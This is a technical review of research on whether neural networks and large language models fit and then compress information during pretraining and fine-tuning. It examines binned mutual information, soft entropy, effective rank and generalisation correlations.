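They trained 50 tanh networks and 50 ReLU networks. In both kinds, the output layer fitted and then compressed. The last hidden layer of the tanh networks did the same, except that a small compression also interrupted its fitting phase. The earlier tanh layers kept nearly all their information throughout training. The hidden layers of the ReLU networks fitted but compressed little or not at all. The difference between tanh and ReLU that Saxe and colleagues reported was therefore not just an estimation error. But these results are averages over 50 runs, so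 some individual ReLU networks may have compressed, as some did in Chelombiev and colleagues' experiments.

Lorenzen and colleagues trained a network with ReLU layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 units on the MNIST digits. The narrow layers compressed slightly after about 1,500 epochs, but the two-unit layer limited accuracy to around 90%. Networks with wider layers exceeded 95% accuracy, and the information in their hidden layers stayed at its maximum throughout training.

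Nothnagel and Geiger object that these measurements used far too few samples. Eight units with 256 values each have about 10¹⁹ possible patterns, so by their rule a reliable estimate would need around 10³⁵ samples. The objection applies to MNIST, where the images are a sample of all the digits people might write. A layer that gives every image in the dataset its own pattern might still give the same pattern to many unseen digits. The objection doesn't apply to the 2017 task, because Lorenzen and colleagues ran all 4,096 equally likely inputs through the network, so the frequencies they counted were the true probabilities.

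### 375 binary networks

Binary networks have the fewest patterns to count. Raj, Nayak and Kalyani (*Understanding Learning Dynamics of Binary Neural Networks via Information Bottleneck*, 2020) restricted both weights and activations to −1 and +1. On MNIST, the layers lost information about the input while they gained information about the label. On the 2017 task, they gained label information without a distinct compression phase. Raj and colleagues concluded that binary networks fit and compress at the same time. But their MNIST layers had 20 units, which allow about a million patterns, and Nothnagel and Geiger consider that too many to estimate from that dataset.

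Geiger also describes an experiment by Nguyen and Choi, who used binary units that switch on at random with known probabilities. They could calculate the information without estimating it from samples, and they found that it rose throughout training. No compression phase appeared even when they added a term rewarding compression to the training objective.

Nothnagel and Geiger's own study covered more networks and, with few exceptions, only layers narrow enough to measure. They ran 125 experiments three times each, for 375 networks in total, and trained every network for 3,000 epochs. The datasets were the 2017 task, MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The fully connected hidden layers had binary activations but ordinary weights. Many of the experiments used weight decay, which penalises large weights, at ten different strengths.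 For each layer, they calculated a compression factor:

ρ = (I_max − I_last) / I_max

I_max is the highest estimate of I(X;Z) at any epoch, and I_last is the average over the last 50 epochs. A layer that peaked at 8 bits and finished at 4 would have a compression factor of 50%.

All the experiments showed some compression, and in a large majority the compression factor was at least 25%. In one MNIST network, the last hidden layer ended with slightly more than log₂ 10 (about 3.32) bits of information, which suggests that it had nearly reduced the images to ten patterns, one for each digit.

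Nothnagel and Geiger call this late-stage compression, but the compression factor can't show that the compression came late. The factor is positive whenever information peaks before training ends, even if information is rising again in the final epochs. In all three networks whose paths they present in detail, information peaked at the first epoch. Random starting weights produce varied binary patterns, so these networks began with a lot of information about the input and could gain little more. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, most of the compression came before the rise in label information, the reverse of the 2017 order. The study is good evidence that small binary networks lose information during training, but weak evidence of a separate compression phase.

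A language model that started losing information at the first step of fine-tuning would also show compression by this measure, even though no fitting phase came first.

### Trained and random weights in larger networks

Nobody can count the patterns in a full-sized network, but researchers can ask how well a layer's input can be reconstructed from its output. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) did this in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* for nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A convolutional layer applies the same filters to one small patch of its input at a time. For each layer, they fitted a linear decoder that takes the output for a patch and tries to reconstruct the patch. They then calculated recoverability on held-out images:

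R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the patches)

Recoverability is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average patch. In seven of the nine networks, it fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one position.

Much of this loss comes from the architecture rather than from learning to discard detail. Whatever its weights, a layer must lose some information if it has fewer outputs than its input has important directions. To isolate the effect of training, Spiridonov and colleagues replaced each layer's weights with random ones and measured recoverability on the same patches. They also included four networks trained on CIFAR-10 or the similar CIFAR-100. In 10 of the 13 networks, the trained weights preserved less of the input on average than the random ones. The average differences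 were small, from −0.103 to +0.039, and three of the ten negative ones were smaller than 0.01 in magnitude, which they treat as too small to rely on.

They also copied single properties of the trained weights onto random weights. Copying only the directions the trained filters respond to raised recoverability in 11 of the 13 networks. Copying only the filters' strengths lowered it in all 13, and so did matching how often each unit was active. Training therefore changes a layer in ways that partly cancel out, so a small net difference doesn't mean that the layer is unchanged.

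Recoverability also differs from mutual information because it gives most weight to the directions in which patches vary most, whereas mutual information also counts fine detail. Spiridonov and colleagues compared the two in simplified models of network layers where they could calculate both exactly. In two of the layers, the trained filters kept less information than random filters but allowed a better reconstruction when noise was low. The study compares trained networks with random ones, so it can't show when during training the changes happened. For a fine-tuned language model, the equivalent baseline would be the checkpoint from just before fine-tuning.

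### Whether compression improves generalisation

Nothnagel and Geiger also tested whether networks that kept less information about their inputs were more accurate on held-out data. They used rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is negative if networks that keep less information tend to be more accurate. The table gives their results for the last hidden layer of each type of network.

| Network | 2017 task | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
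|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of 10, 8, 6 and 4 units | 0.55 | – | – | – |
| First layer of 1,024 units, then 20, 20, 20 and 10 | – | −0.76 | −0.36 | – |
| LeNet5 (convolutional) | – | −0.57 | −0.29* | −0.64 |
| LeNet5, varied layer widths | – | – | – | 0.49 |
| LeNet5, smaller layers | – | – | – | −0.26* |
| Layers of 50, 10 and 10 units | – | 0.38 | 0.77 | – |
| Bottleneck | – | 0.68 | 0.86 | – |
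| Hourglass | – | 0.78 | 0.60 | – |

\* Not statistically significant.

Of the 19 correlations, including those for earlier layers, twelve are significantly positive, meaning that networks that kept more information were more accurate. Only four are significantly negative, whereas most would be negative if compression generally helped.

Nothnagel and Geiger explain that a representation can shrink either because it drops irrelevant detail or because it becomes useless for the task. In the coin example, where the target is the first of two flips, dropping either flip lowers I(X;Z) from 2 bits to 1. Only I(Y;Z) shows whether the representation kept the first flip.

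Some of the positive correlations probably reflect this kind of damage. The bottleneck and hourglass groups include networks that pass everything through a layer of two binary units. This layer can produce only four patterns, which can't separate ten classes, so these networks must have both low information and low accuracy. Increasing weight decay can also move a network from overfitting to a good fit and then to underfitting, so the sign of the correlation depends on which part of that range the experiment covers.

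The older evidence is also mixed. Geiger judged the case against a causal link between compression and generalisation to be stronger than the case for it. Saxe and colleagues trained two linear networks, one that generalised well and one that overfitted, and neither compressed. A badly overfitted tanh network did compress. Chelombiev and colleagues, however, found that compression in the output layer was associated with better generalisation. Geiger considered this plausible because a network uses fewer output patterns as it grows more confident in its answers.

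*Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, Petzka and colleagues, 2026) studied about 500 networks with built-in noise, which keeps the true information finite. In one group, the training objective traded retained information against classification performance. Networks in this group that retained more information were more accurate (rank correlation 0.74 on test data) and had tighter class clusters, so tighter clustering didn't mean less information. This is possible because strong noise can remove information without bringing a class's representations closer together, and tight clusters can still hold a lot of information if the noise is weak enough. In the other group, which used a form of dropout (random noise that multiplies the activations), accuracy was only weakly related to information.

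Good generalisation doesn't require information loss in the hidden layers. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) built *i-RevNet*, an image classifier whose input can be reconstructed exactly from any layer before the final projection onto the classes. Its error rate on ImageNet was 24.7%, the same as a standard network's, although it needed about seven times as many parameters. A version with roughly the standard number of parameters had an error rate of 26.7%.

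Compression isn't sufficient for good generalisation either. A network could memorise the label of every training example and answer "yes" to everything else. Its answer would carry at most 1 bit about the input, which is extreme compression, but the network would have learned nothing that applies to new inputs. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues (2020) used a counterexample of this sort to refute a proposed generalisation guarantee based on I(X;Z) alone.

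Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, proved a guarantee that avoids the problem. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, it limits the gap between test loss and training loss to

√[ (I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S)) / n ]

The first term is the information that the representation Z keeps about the input beyond what the label provides. The second is how much the encoder φ, the part of the network that computes Z, depends on the training set S, which has n examples. A network that memorises its training set can make the first term small, but the second will be large.

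Kawaguchi and colleagues then trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10. Estimated information about the input, averaged over layers, had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the gap between training and test loss, so networks that kept less information tended to have smaller gaps. Their best combined measure, which adds the encoder term, raised the correlation only to 0.86. This is the best evidence that compression helps, but the networks were deterministic, so the estimates depend on noise added for the measurement. A small gap also doesn't imply high accuracy, because a network that has learned almost nothing does about equally badly on training and test data. This may partly explain why Nothnagel and Geiger, who measured accuracy, got such different results.

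Another way to predict the gap is to measure how much a network has to learn from its training labels, without estimating I(X;Z). Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* by training on the first part of the data, scoring the network's predictions for the next part, adding that part to the training set and repeating. Their measure is the total loss on these predictions minus the final network's loss on the same labels, and it is low if the network learns the pattern from few examples. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its correlation with the generalisation error was above 0.9. Yang and colleagues relate the measure to the length of the shortest description of the network's weights. That length also limits Kawaguchi and colleagues' encoder term. The compression that matters for generalisation may therefore be in the weights, which an information plane doesn't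 show.

If developers freeze the pretrained layers and train only a few new ones on top, the encoder doesn't depend on the fine-tuning data. Kawaguchi and colleagues prove that the guarantee then needs only the representation term. If fine-tuning updates every layer, the guarantee also needs the encoder term, though they expect it to be smaller than in a network trained from scratch.

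## Do large language models fit and then compress during pretraining?

Large language models are too big for exact counting, and the 2017 binning method is impractical for them too. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning is Forgetting* that 50 bins per unit would take 50 times as much memory as the activations, and one of the models they study has 5,120 units in each of its 64 layers.

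Researchers have turned to two measures that take less compute. Soft entropy estimates information from the directions in which activation vectors point. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions over which the vectors spread. Both rise and fall during pretraining, but a model that ends up compressing by one measure may not by the other.

### Soft entropy

You can picture a layer's activations for one token as an arrow in a space with one dimension per unit. Soft entropy measures how evenly these arrows spread over the possible directions. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, introduced the measure, and Conklin and colleagues later used it to place large language models on the information plane. For one layer, the calculation has five steps:

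1. Scale every activation vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Draw 100 random directions, and use the same ones throughout.
3. Take the cosine between each vector and each random direction. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
4. Divide the cosines by a constant called the temperature and apply a softmax, which turns them into positive shares that add up to one. Each vector now has a share in each of the 100 directions, with the largest shares in the closest ones.
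5. Average the shares over all the tokens in the text, and compute the entropy of the average.

This method splits each vector among several directions, whereas ordinary binning would assign it entirely to the closest one. Conklin and colleagues divide the result by its largest possible value, log 100, so it runs from 0 to 1, and then average over all layers.

To get mutual information, they repeat the last step using only the vectors that belong to one particular token, such as "cat". They do this for every token, weight the results by how common each token is, and subtract:

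I(X;Z) = H(Z) − Σ P(x) H(Z|x)

Suppose a layer has two units, there are four reference directions (right, up, left and down), and the temperature is 0.5. The text contains two equally common tokens, one whose vector always points right and one whose vector always points left. The softmax gives the first token shares of 0.776, 0.105, 0.014 and 0.105, which have an entropy of 1.05 bits. The second token's entropy is the same by symmetry. Averaged over both tokens, the shares are 0.395, 0.105, 0.395 and 0.105, with an entropy of 1.74 bits. The estimated information is the difference, 0.69 bits.

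The true value is 1 bit, because you can always identify the token from its vector. The estimate is lower because the softmax blurs the differences between directions. At a temperature of 2, the estimate for the same vectors would be only 0.08 bits.

The estimate equals the information you would get if someone picked one reference direction at random, according to the vector's shares, and told you only which one they picked. The choice can't contain more information than the vector itself, so apart from sampling error, soft entropy gives a lower limit on the true mutual information. This limit can fall during training while the true value stays the same.

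For a language model, X is the text up to and including the current token, and Y is the text that follows. Long stretches of text rarely repeat, so there would be nothing to average over. Conklin and colleagues therefore shorten X to the last one, two, three or four tokens and Y to the same number of following tokens. They use 10,000 samples from C4, a large collection of web pages, and read at most 512 tokens of each. The estimates for one to three tokens stabilize by about 5,000 samples, but many four-token sequences are too rare for a reliable estimate. If a sequence occurs only once, H(Z|x) comes from a single vector and is usually too low, which makes the estimated information too high.

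### The OLMo2 models

Conklin and colleagues concentrated on the OLMo2 models because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few that publish checkpoints from the middle of pretraining. In the 7B model (about 7 billion weights), estimated information about the next token rose first. Information about the current token then fell, while information about the next token stayed roughly level. These are the fitting and compression phases of the 2017 experiment, in the order the theory predicts.

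Compression began as the model's loss on C4 started to level off. The loss could stop falling in the small 2017 networks, which trained on the same examples thousands of times. A language model usually trains on most of its text only once, and its loss keeps falling slowly, so the shift to compression was more gradual.

The 32B model also fitted and then compressed. The 7B model showed the same pattern when Conklin and colleagues used exam questions or post-training data instead of web pages, and when they used 50 reference directions instead of 100.

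The results match the theory less closely when X and Y each cover three or four tokens. In that case, information about both the input and the following text fell in the later part of training. Conklin and colleagues suggest that this happens because the input and the target come from the same running text, so a model can't easily discard information about one without losing information about the other. That may be right, but the information bottleneck favours discarding input information that isn't needed to predict the target. When their 2017 networks also lost label information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby treated that loss as harmful.

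Conklin and colleagues also claim that the larger models approach optimal compression. They measure this with the ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z), which they call optimality. It is 1 if all the information the representation keeps about the input is also about the target. In the OLMo2 7B model, the ratio rose as the loss levelled off.

However, a ratio of 1 may be impossible to reach. Suppose X is a coin flip and Y is a friend's report of it that is wrong one time in ten. A representation that copies X has 1 bit of information about X and 0.53 bits about Y, and no representation of X could raise the ratio to 1. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that the true limit can be stricter than theirs. They tried to compute it numerically, but the method began to fail for vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens.

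The ratio can also exceed 1 when X is only the current token, because the representation still depends on earlier tokens, which may help to predict Y. The ratio is useful for comparing checkpoints, but it doesn't show how close a model is to the best possible compression.

### Smaller models and shorter training

The OLMo2 1B model fitted but did not compress in the same way. After the first phase, its path oscillated and drifted slowly away from the line where the ratio is 1. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model may need a minimum number of weights to compress data of a given complexity.

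They found a similar pattern in SmolLM2, a family of small models trained on unusually large amounts of text. The 1.7B version expanded and then compressed somewhat, but did not approach the line. The two smaller versions showed little compression, although their published checkpoints start late in training.

The pattern is reversed in Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI built for research, so size can't be the whole explanation. The 1.4B model fitted and then compressed, while the 6.9B model was still expanding late in training. Every Pythia model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens, whereas OLMo2 1B was trained on 4 trillion. Conklin and colleagues conclude that the larger Pythia model was undertrained, and that the smaller one may have compressed better than OLMo2 1B because it had much less data to compress.

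Whether a model compresses may be related to the number of training tokens per weight. Pythia 6.9B saw about 43 tokens per weight and was still expanding. Pythia 1.4B saw about 210 and OLMo2 7B about 570, and both compressed. OLMo2 1B saw about 4,000 and SmolLM2 1.7B about 6,500, and neither approached the line. This pattern is consistent with the idea that a model can fail to compress because it has had too little training or because it has too much data for its size. But there are only five models, and the three families they come from also differ in their data and training methods.

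### Soft entropy and benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues then compared 47 finished models from six families. They calculated the rank correlation between the models' soft-entropy measures and their average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following.

| Measure | Rank correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token | −0.38 |
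| Information about the next token | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Ratio of the two (optimality) | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

For preference information, X is the label for whether raters preferred or rejected a response, and the text comes from the Tülu 3 preference data. This measure had the strongest correlation with the scores. Conklin and colleagues note that the preferred responses in this data are often the more correct or relevant ones. The measure may therefore partly reflect a model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, an ability that would help on most benchmarks.

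The ratio predicted scores on mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge but not on instruction following, where its correlation was 0.07. Preference information had a correlation of 0.39 with instruction following.

These correlations can't show whether a compression phase makes a model better. They compare finished models rather than stages of training, and the models come from developers with different data, budgets and methods. A developer with better data might produce a model with both a higher ratio and higher scores, even if neither affected the other.

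### Effective rank

The other measure, effective rank, describes only geometry. Take the vectors that a layer produces for many inputs, and find the direction along which they vary most. Then find the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on, until you have as many directions as units. Each direction accounts for some share p of the total variance. Li and colleagues use a version called RankMe:

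effective rank = exp(−Σ p ln p)

If the variance is spread equally over k directions, the effective rank is k. If four directions account for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of the variance, the entropy of these shares is 1.75 bits, and the effective rank is 2^1.75, or about 3.4. The last two directions count for less because the vectors vary less along them.

Effective rank can fall without any loss of information. Suppose a layer has two units that vary independently and equally, so its effective rank is 2. Dividing the second unit's activations by 10 cuts its variance to a hundredth. The units' shares of the total variance become 0.990 and 0.010, and the effective rank drops to about 1.06. Multiplying the second unit by 10 recovers the original vectors exactly, so true mutual information is unchanged.

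Information can also fall while effective rank stays the same. If you kept only the sign of each activation, replacing every positive number with 1 and every negative number with −1, two independent units centred on zero would still have an effective rank of 2, but each would have at most 1 bit of information.

### Collapse, expansion and contraction

Li and colleagues measured effective rank in OLMo2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights and in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. They ran 15,000 text sequences from FineWeb, another collection of web pages, through each checkpoint and took the last layer's representation of the final token in each sequence. They chose this representation because the model predicts the next token directly from it.

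The effective rank first collapsed while the learning rate was still ramping up, and early checkpoints produced repetitive text that had little to do with the prompt. The rank then rose to two or three times its minimum, and finally fell as variance became concentrated in the strongest directions. Li and colleagues call the last two stages "entropy-seeking" and "compression-seeking", but they measured geometric expansion and contraction, not information about the input.

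The pattern was similar in intermediate layers, on other datasets and in Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters. There may be more than three stages, because OLMo2 7B showed signs of further expansion and contraction late in pretraining.

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, found a similar pattern in Pythia 1.4B. They measured how representations vary across tokens within one document, whereas Li and colleagues compared final tokens across many sequences. The number of directions in which the representations varied dropped sharply, recovered and fell again late in training. This makes it less likely that the pattern occurs only in final tokens.

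The stages also coincided with changes in what the Pythia models could do. Li and colleagues tested how closely each model's predictions followed the frequencies of word sequences in its training text. The match improved during expansion, peaked near the end of that stage, and then levelled off or declined slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose suddenly around that peak, so most of the improvement came during contraction. They suggest that models learn short word patterns during expansion and learn to use longer contexts during contraction.

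Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both stages. In five Pythia models, its correlation with effective rank over the course of training ranged from −0.64 to −0.89. But accuracy tends to rise during training, and effective rank falls for much of it, so the two would probably correlate even if they had nothing to do with each other. Li and colleagues describe their findings as "primarily correlational".

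One of their experiments suggests that contraction does not discard what a model needs. When they kept only the ten directions with the most variance in Pythia 1B's representations, its SciQ accuracy fell from 83.8% to 22.5%, slightly worse than guessing among four answers. When they removed those ten directions and kept the rest, accuracy was 84.9%. The model therefore needed lower-variance directions for the task, but not the top ten. Effective rank gives little weight to a low-variance direction even if the model relies on it, just as the second unit barely affected it in the rescaling example.

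Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, give another reason not to treat effective rank as a measure of quality. They trained 108 small OLMo-style models, varying the size, the amount of data and the training settings. They mainly measured the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the last layer's representation into a score for every token that could come next. Larger batches consistently raised this matrix's effective rank but did not always improve performance. Weaker weight decay lowered the rank but had no consistent effect on performance. The last layer's representations changed little with these settings and did not explain the differences in performance either.

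Their results also give reason for caution about the smallest Pythia models. Late in training, the effective rank of Pythia 14M's unembedding matrix dropped sharply while its loss got worse. Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo model that matched Pythia 14M in nearly every respect, and the OLMo model showed neither change. Another version, trained on less data with smaller batches, had a much lower effective rank but no rise in loss. They suspect that Pythia's unusual arrangement of attention layers contributed to the problem.

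Low effective rank can still matter when a model's weights are rounded. Some of Kulkarni and colleagues' smallest models had extremely low rank and performed well, but they performed much worse after quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision. One possible explanation is that weak directions held useful information that rounding destroyed. Dividing a number by 10 is reversible in exact arithmetic, but it may not be if the computer then keeps only a few digits.

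### A toy model of contraction

To find out why contraction happens, Li and colleagues built a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. It multiplies each input by one matrix to get a representation, then multiplies that by a second matrix to get a score for each class. The classes stand in for the tokens in a vocabulary. Training uses gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for language models, which is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability.

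They proved that a direction in the representation grows at a rate proportional to its current strength and to how well it lines up with the model's remaining errors. They also found that the model learns common classes before rare ones. Together these produce three stages:

- The most common classes separate from one another, and the representation lines up with the directions that distinguish them.
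- The representation expands as the model becomes more confident about the common classes, and its effective rank rises.
- The rare classes begin to separate. There are too few dimensions to give each class its own, so they have to share existing directions. The strongest direction grows faster than the others, and effective rank falls.

Contraction disappeared when Li and colleagues made every class equally common, gave the model nearly as many dimensions as classes (three for four classes), or replaced cross-entropy with squared error. In each case, effective rank rose or levelled off instead. In this model, contraction therefore needs skewed class frequencies, too few dimensions for the number of classes, and cross-entropy loss. Pretraining meets all three conditions, because some tokens are much more common than others, the vocabulary is far larger than the number of units in a layer,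 and the loss is cross-entropy.

During contraction in the toy model, the effective rank falls because one direction grows faster than another, not because the model is forgetting. The model is learning to tell rare classes apart at the same time, and its representations are becoming more useful for predicting the target.

The toy model is linear, and its inputs are at right angles to one another, so learning one example doesn't directly affect the others. Li and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic for language. The experiment shows that these three conditions can produce contraction, but not that they cause it in a model with many nonlinear layers.

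### Where the two measures disagree

The table compares the later part of pretraining for four models that both research groups studied.

| Model | Estimated information about the input (Conklin and colleagues) | Effective rank (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | Falls | Falls |
| Pythia 6.9B | Still expanding | Falls |
| OLMo2 1B | Oscillates, without approaching the line | Falls |
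| OLMo2 7B | Falls | Falls, with signs of further cycles |

The measures agree on Pythia 1.4B and OLMo2 7B but not on the other two models. Both measures could still be right, because contraction and compression are different quantities.

Effective rank describes the total spread of the representations, whereas mutual information is that total minus the spread that remains once the input token is known. If the overall entropy, H(Z), falls by 0.1 while the entropy given the token, H(Z|X), falls by 0.2, the total spread shrinks but the estimated information about the token rises by 0.1.

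In *Representations as Language*, Conklin and Smith (2024) saw this happen in much smaller transformers trained to translate sentences into formal representations of their meaning. They binned each unit separately to estimate entropy and information. Late in training, the overall entropy slowly fell, but information about pairs of neighbouring words rose. The models' internal representations were becoming more compact overall while distinguishing better between word pairs.

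*Information Structure in Mappings* gives some evidence that this explains the disagreement. In five training runs of Pythia 410M, overall soft entropy fell quickly, rose, and then fell again late in training. This pattern is much closer to Li and colleagues' collapse, expansion and contraction than to a simple fitting phase followed by compression. Soft entropy and effective rank may therefore show largely the same changes in total spread, and differ when soft entropy is used to estimate information about particular tokens. In the same paper, overall soft entropy did not fall late in BERT's training, so even the contraction of the total spread may not occur in every language model.

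Vector length may also matter, because a few very long vectors can dominate the variance and lower the effective rank, whereas soft entropy weights every vector equally. Language models do produce such vectors, so Song and colleagues removed tokens with unusually long ones before measuring. Conklin and colleagues also averaged over all tokens and layers, while Li and colleagues' main results come from the last layer's representation of the final token. Calculating both measures from the same vectors would be the simplest way to find out which of these differences matters, but neither group did this.

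### Do the old objections to binning still apply?

Soft entropy is a softened form of binning, so the estimate can fall, as it did in the 2017 experiment, while the true information about the current token stays at the token's full entropy. The estimates are far below that entropy. The highest value Conklin and colleagues report for any finished model is 0.15 on their scale from 0 to 1, or about 1 bit.

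Models retain more than that in at least some layers. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to predict the current token from a layer's activations, choosing from the whole vocabulary. In several recent models, the classifiers were highly accurate in the earliest layers. Accuracy was lowest around the middle layers and partly recovered in later ones. This dip is across the layers of a finished model, so it is not a compression phase in training.

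Conklin and colleagues defend turning continuous activations into discrete shares. The usual alternative, the entropy formula for continuous quantities, can give any value from minus infinity to infinity, and the result changes when you rescale the data. It also requires fitting a probability distribution first. They call their approach imperfect but say it makes few assumptions.

Rescaling can also change soft entropy. Multiplying all the activations by the same number has no effect, because the first step removes length. But if you multiply one unit's activations by a very large number, almost every vector turns towards one end of that unit's axis or the other. Soft entropy then falls, even though dividing by the same number would reverse the change. A fall in soft entropy, like a fall in effective rank, can therefore reflect a reversible change in geometry rather than a loss of information.

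Conklin and Smith conceded much of this about their earlier binned estimates. Citing Goldfeld and colleagues, they wrote that such estimates reflect clustering more than true entropy, and argued that measuring clustering was enough for their purposes. Conklin and colleagues likewise don't claim to estimate the entropy of a model's true distribution. They aim to compare models and checkpoints on the same text, which soft entropy can do. But a fall in the estimate is weak support for the claim in their title that learning is forgetting, because the tokens' vectors may point in more similar directions and still be distinguishable.

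The accuracy tests for soft entropy are also limited. *Information Structure in Mappings* checked it against known answers only for Gaussian distributions with at most 256 dimensions. In those tests, soft entropy was more accurate than full binning and slightly less accurate than clustering. According to the paper, mixtures of Gaussians would resemble a model's representations more closely, but there is no exact formula to check those estimates against.

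Because the estimate ignores vector length, it doesn't change when growing weights only make every vector longer, so this growth can't create the appearance of compression as it did with the 2017 bins. But the estimate also misses any information in the lengths. Conklin and colleagues reply that including length would require them to find the range of the activations before measuring, which would make the method much slower. They add that comparing directions is standard practice in language research, and cite evidence that length mostly reflects how common a word is. But how common a word is gives some information about which word it was, so ignoring length still discards some information about the input.

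The temperature plays the same role as bin size. It has to be low in a large model because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly all at right angles. In a layer with 5,120 units, even the closest of 100 random directions will typically be about 88 degrees away from a given vector. With a high temperature, the softmax would give every direction almost the same share. Conklin and colleagues therefore set the temperature from the number of units d and the number of reference directions m, using a more exact version of this formula:

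temperature ≈ 1/√(2d ln m)

For 5,120 units and 100 directions, it gives about 0.0046. *Information Structure in Mappings* had used 0.01 for every model, a value chosen after tests on reference distributions.

Since the new formula depends only on d and m, the temperature stays the same throughout a model's training, so changes in temperature can't create a compression phase. But the temperature does determine which changes the estimate can detect, as bin size did in Geiger's example of four clusters. If training pulls the vectors for each token into a tighter group, the estimate may change at one temperature and barely change at another. Conklin and colleagues varied the text, the number of reference directions and the weighting of common tokens, but they report no tests at other temperatures. Halving the number of directions changes the temperature in their formula by less than 10%, so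 we can learn little from that test about whether the compression phase would still appear at a much higher or lower temperature.

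## What happens to representations during supervised tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning?

Fine-tuning starts from a model that pretraining has already organised, usually makes only a few passes over its data, and often penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Any of these differences could keep fine-tuning from repeating the fitting and compression phases reported in 2017.

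### Why the old pattern might not recur

The 2017 networks began with random weights, so fitting could improve their representations a lot. But a pretrained language model may already represent what fine-tuning rewards it for using.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions. In one task, the models judged whether statements were true, including some that contained a negation. Probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations, identified true statements almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training corrected their answers. On this task, the representations already contained almost all the information about the target, so the answers could improve without a fitting phase.

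Post-training could also make answers worse. The same models judged whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. Probes separated the two kinds well, but on average the models' own answers separated them less well after post-training than before. Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a fine-tuning dataset. The answers improved for newspaper and textbook passages but became systematically wrong for chat messages, while the results of probes on the texts themselves changed little.

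SFT also usually makes far fewer passes over its data than the 2017 experiments did. Compression began after about 350 epochs in those experiments, while SFT before DPO or a similar method typically runs for only one or two epochs, according to *From SFT to RL* (2026). Few passes don't rule out compression, because OLMo2 7B's estimated information about the current token fell during pretraining even though the model saw most of the text only once. But pretraining covered trillions of tokens, and preference datasets are far smaller. The DPO stages of the Olmo 3 models used roughly 200,000 to 260,000 pairs of responses, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

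RLHF and DPO penalize KL divergence from the starting model. Ordinary SFT doesn't, and some reinforcement learning runs set the penalty to zero. The penalty applies to output probabilities, not activations, so it limits compression only indirectly. A model that must give nearly the same probabilities as before has to keep the information those probabilities depend on. Its representations can still rotate, stretch or shrink, as long as later weights compensate.

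### Effective rank in Tülu 3.1

Li and colleagues provide the most detailed geometric evidence. They followed Tülu 3.1 8B, a fine-tuned Llama model, through SFT, DPO and RLVR, and reran the first two stages with the published settings to get intermediate checkpoints. Effective rank rose steadily during SFT and DPO and fell steadily during RLVR.

The contraction happened during RLVR, a separate stage that began only after preference training had finished, so this sequence doesn't show a fitting phase followed by a compression phase within preference training. The preference training was a single DPO run, and the rank rose from start to finish. Taken at face value, that is geometric expansion with no later contraction. Li and colleagues did not measure an RLHF run with a learned reward model, and they did not estimate information about the input at any stage.

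Their toy model of pretraining doesn't explain the pattern either. In that model, contraction needed cross-entropy loss, skewed class frequencies and fewer dimensions than classes. SFT meets all three conditions, since it still predicts tokens from the same vocabulary with the same loss, yet the rank rose. The rank fell during RLVR, which rewards whole responses instead of using cross-entropy on example text. However, the toy model is trained from scratch, so it may not apply to a model that is already pretrained.

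The stages differed in their data and amount of training as well as their objectives, so we can't tell which of these caused the change at each stage. RLVR also came last, so the rank may have fallen because the model had already gone through two expansions, not because of the reward.

Testing this would require models that went through the stages in a different order or skipped some. The Olmo 3 checkpoints in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* include six models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. If effective rank fell in those models too, the order of the stages would be a less likely explanation. No published study appears to have repeated Li and colleagues' measurements on these models or on any other sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints.

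A cleaner test would change only the loss. Xiaoyi Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, built a framework that keeps the model family, optimiser and learning-rate schedule the same across training methods. The study measured accuracy, not geometry. SimPO, a DPO variant, was the worst of five main methods on grade-school mathematics problems at 1.5 billion weights, with 38.7% correct, but the best of the five methods tested at 7 billion, with 85.8%. If accuracy rankings can reverse between model sizes, changes in effective rank might too, so results from one model may not generalise.

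### Which layer and which text

By contrast, *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared base models with their SFT versions at every layer and found that their effective rank curves were closely matched. In OLMo2 32B, the two models' representations were also very similar up to layer 56, with centred kernel alignment (a similarity measure that ignores rotations and overall scaling) staying above 0.98.

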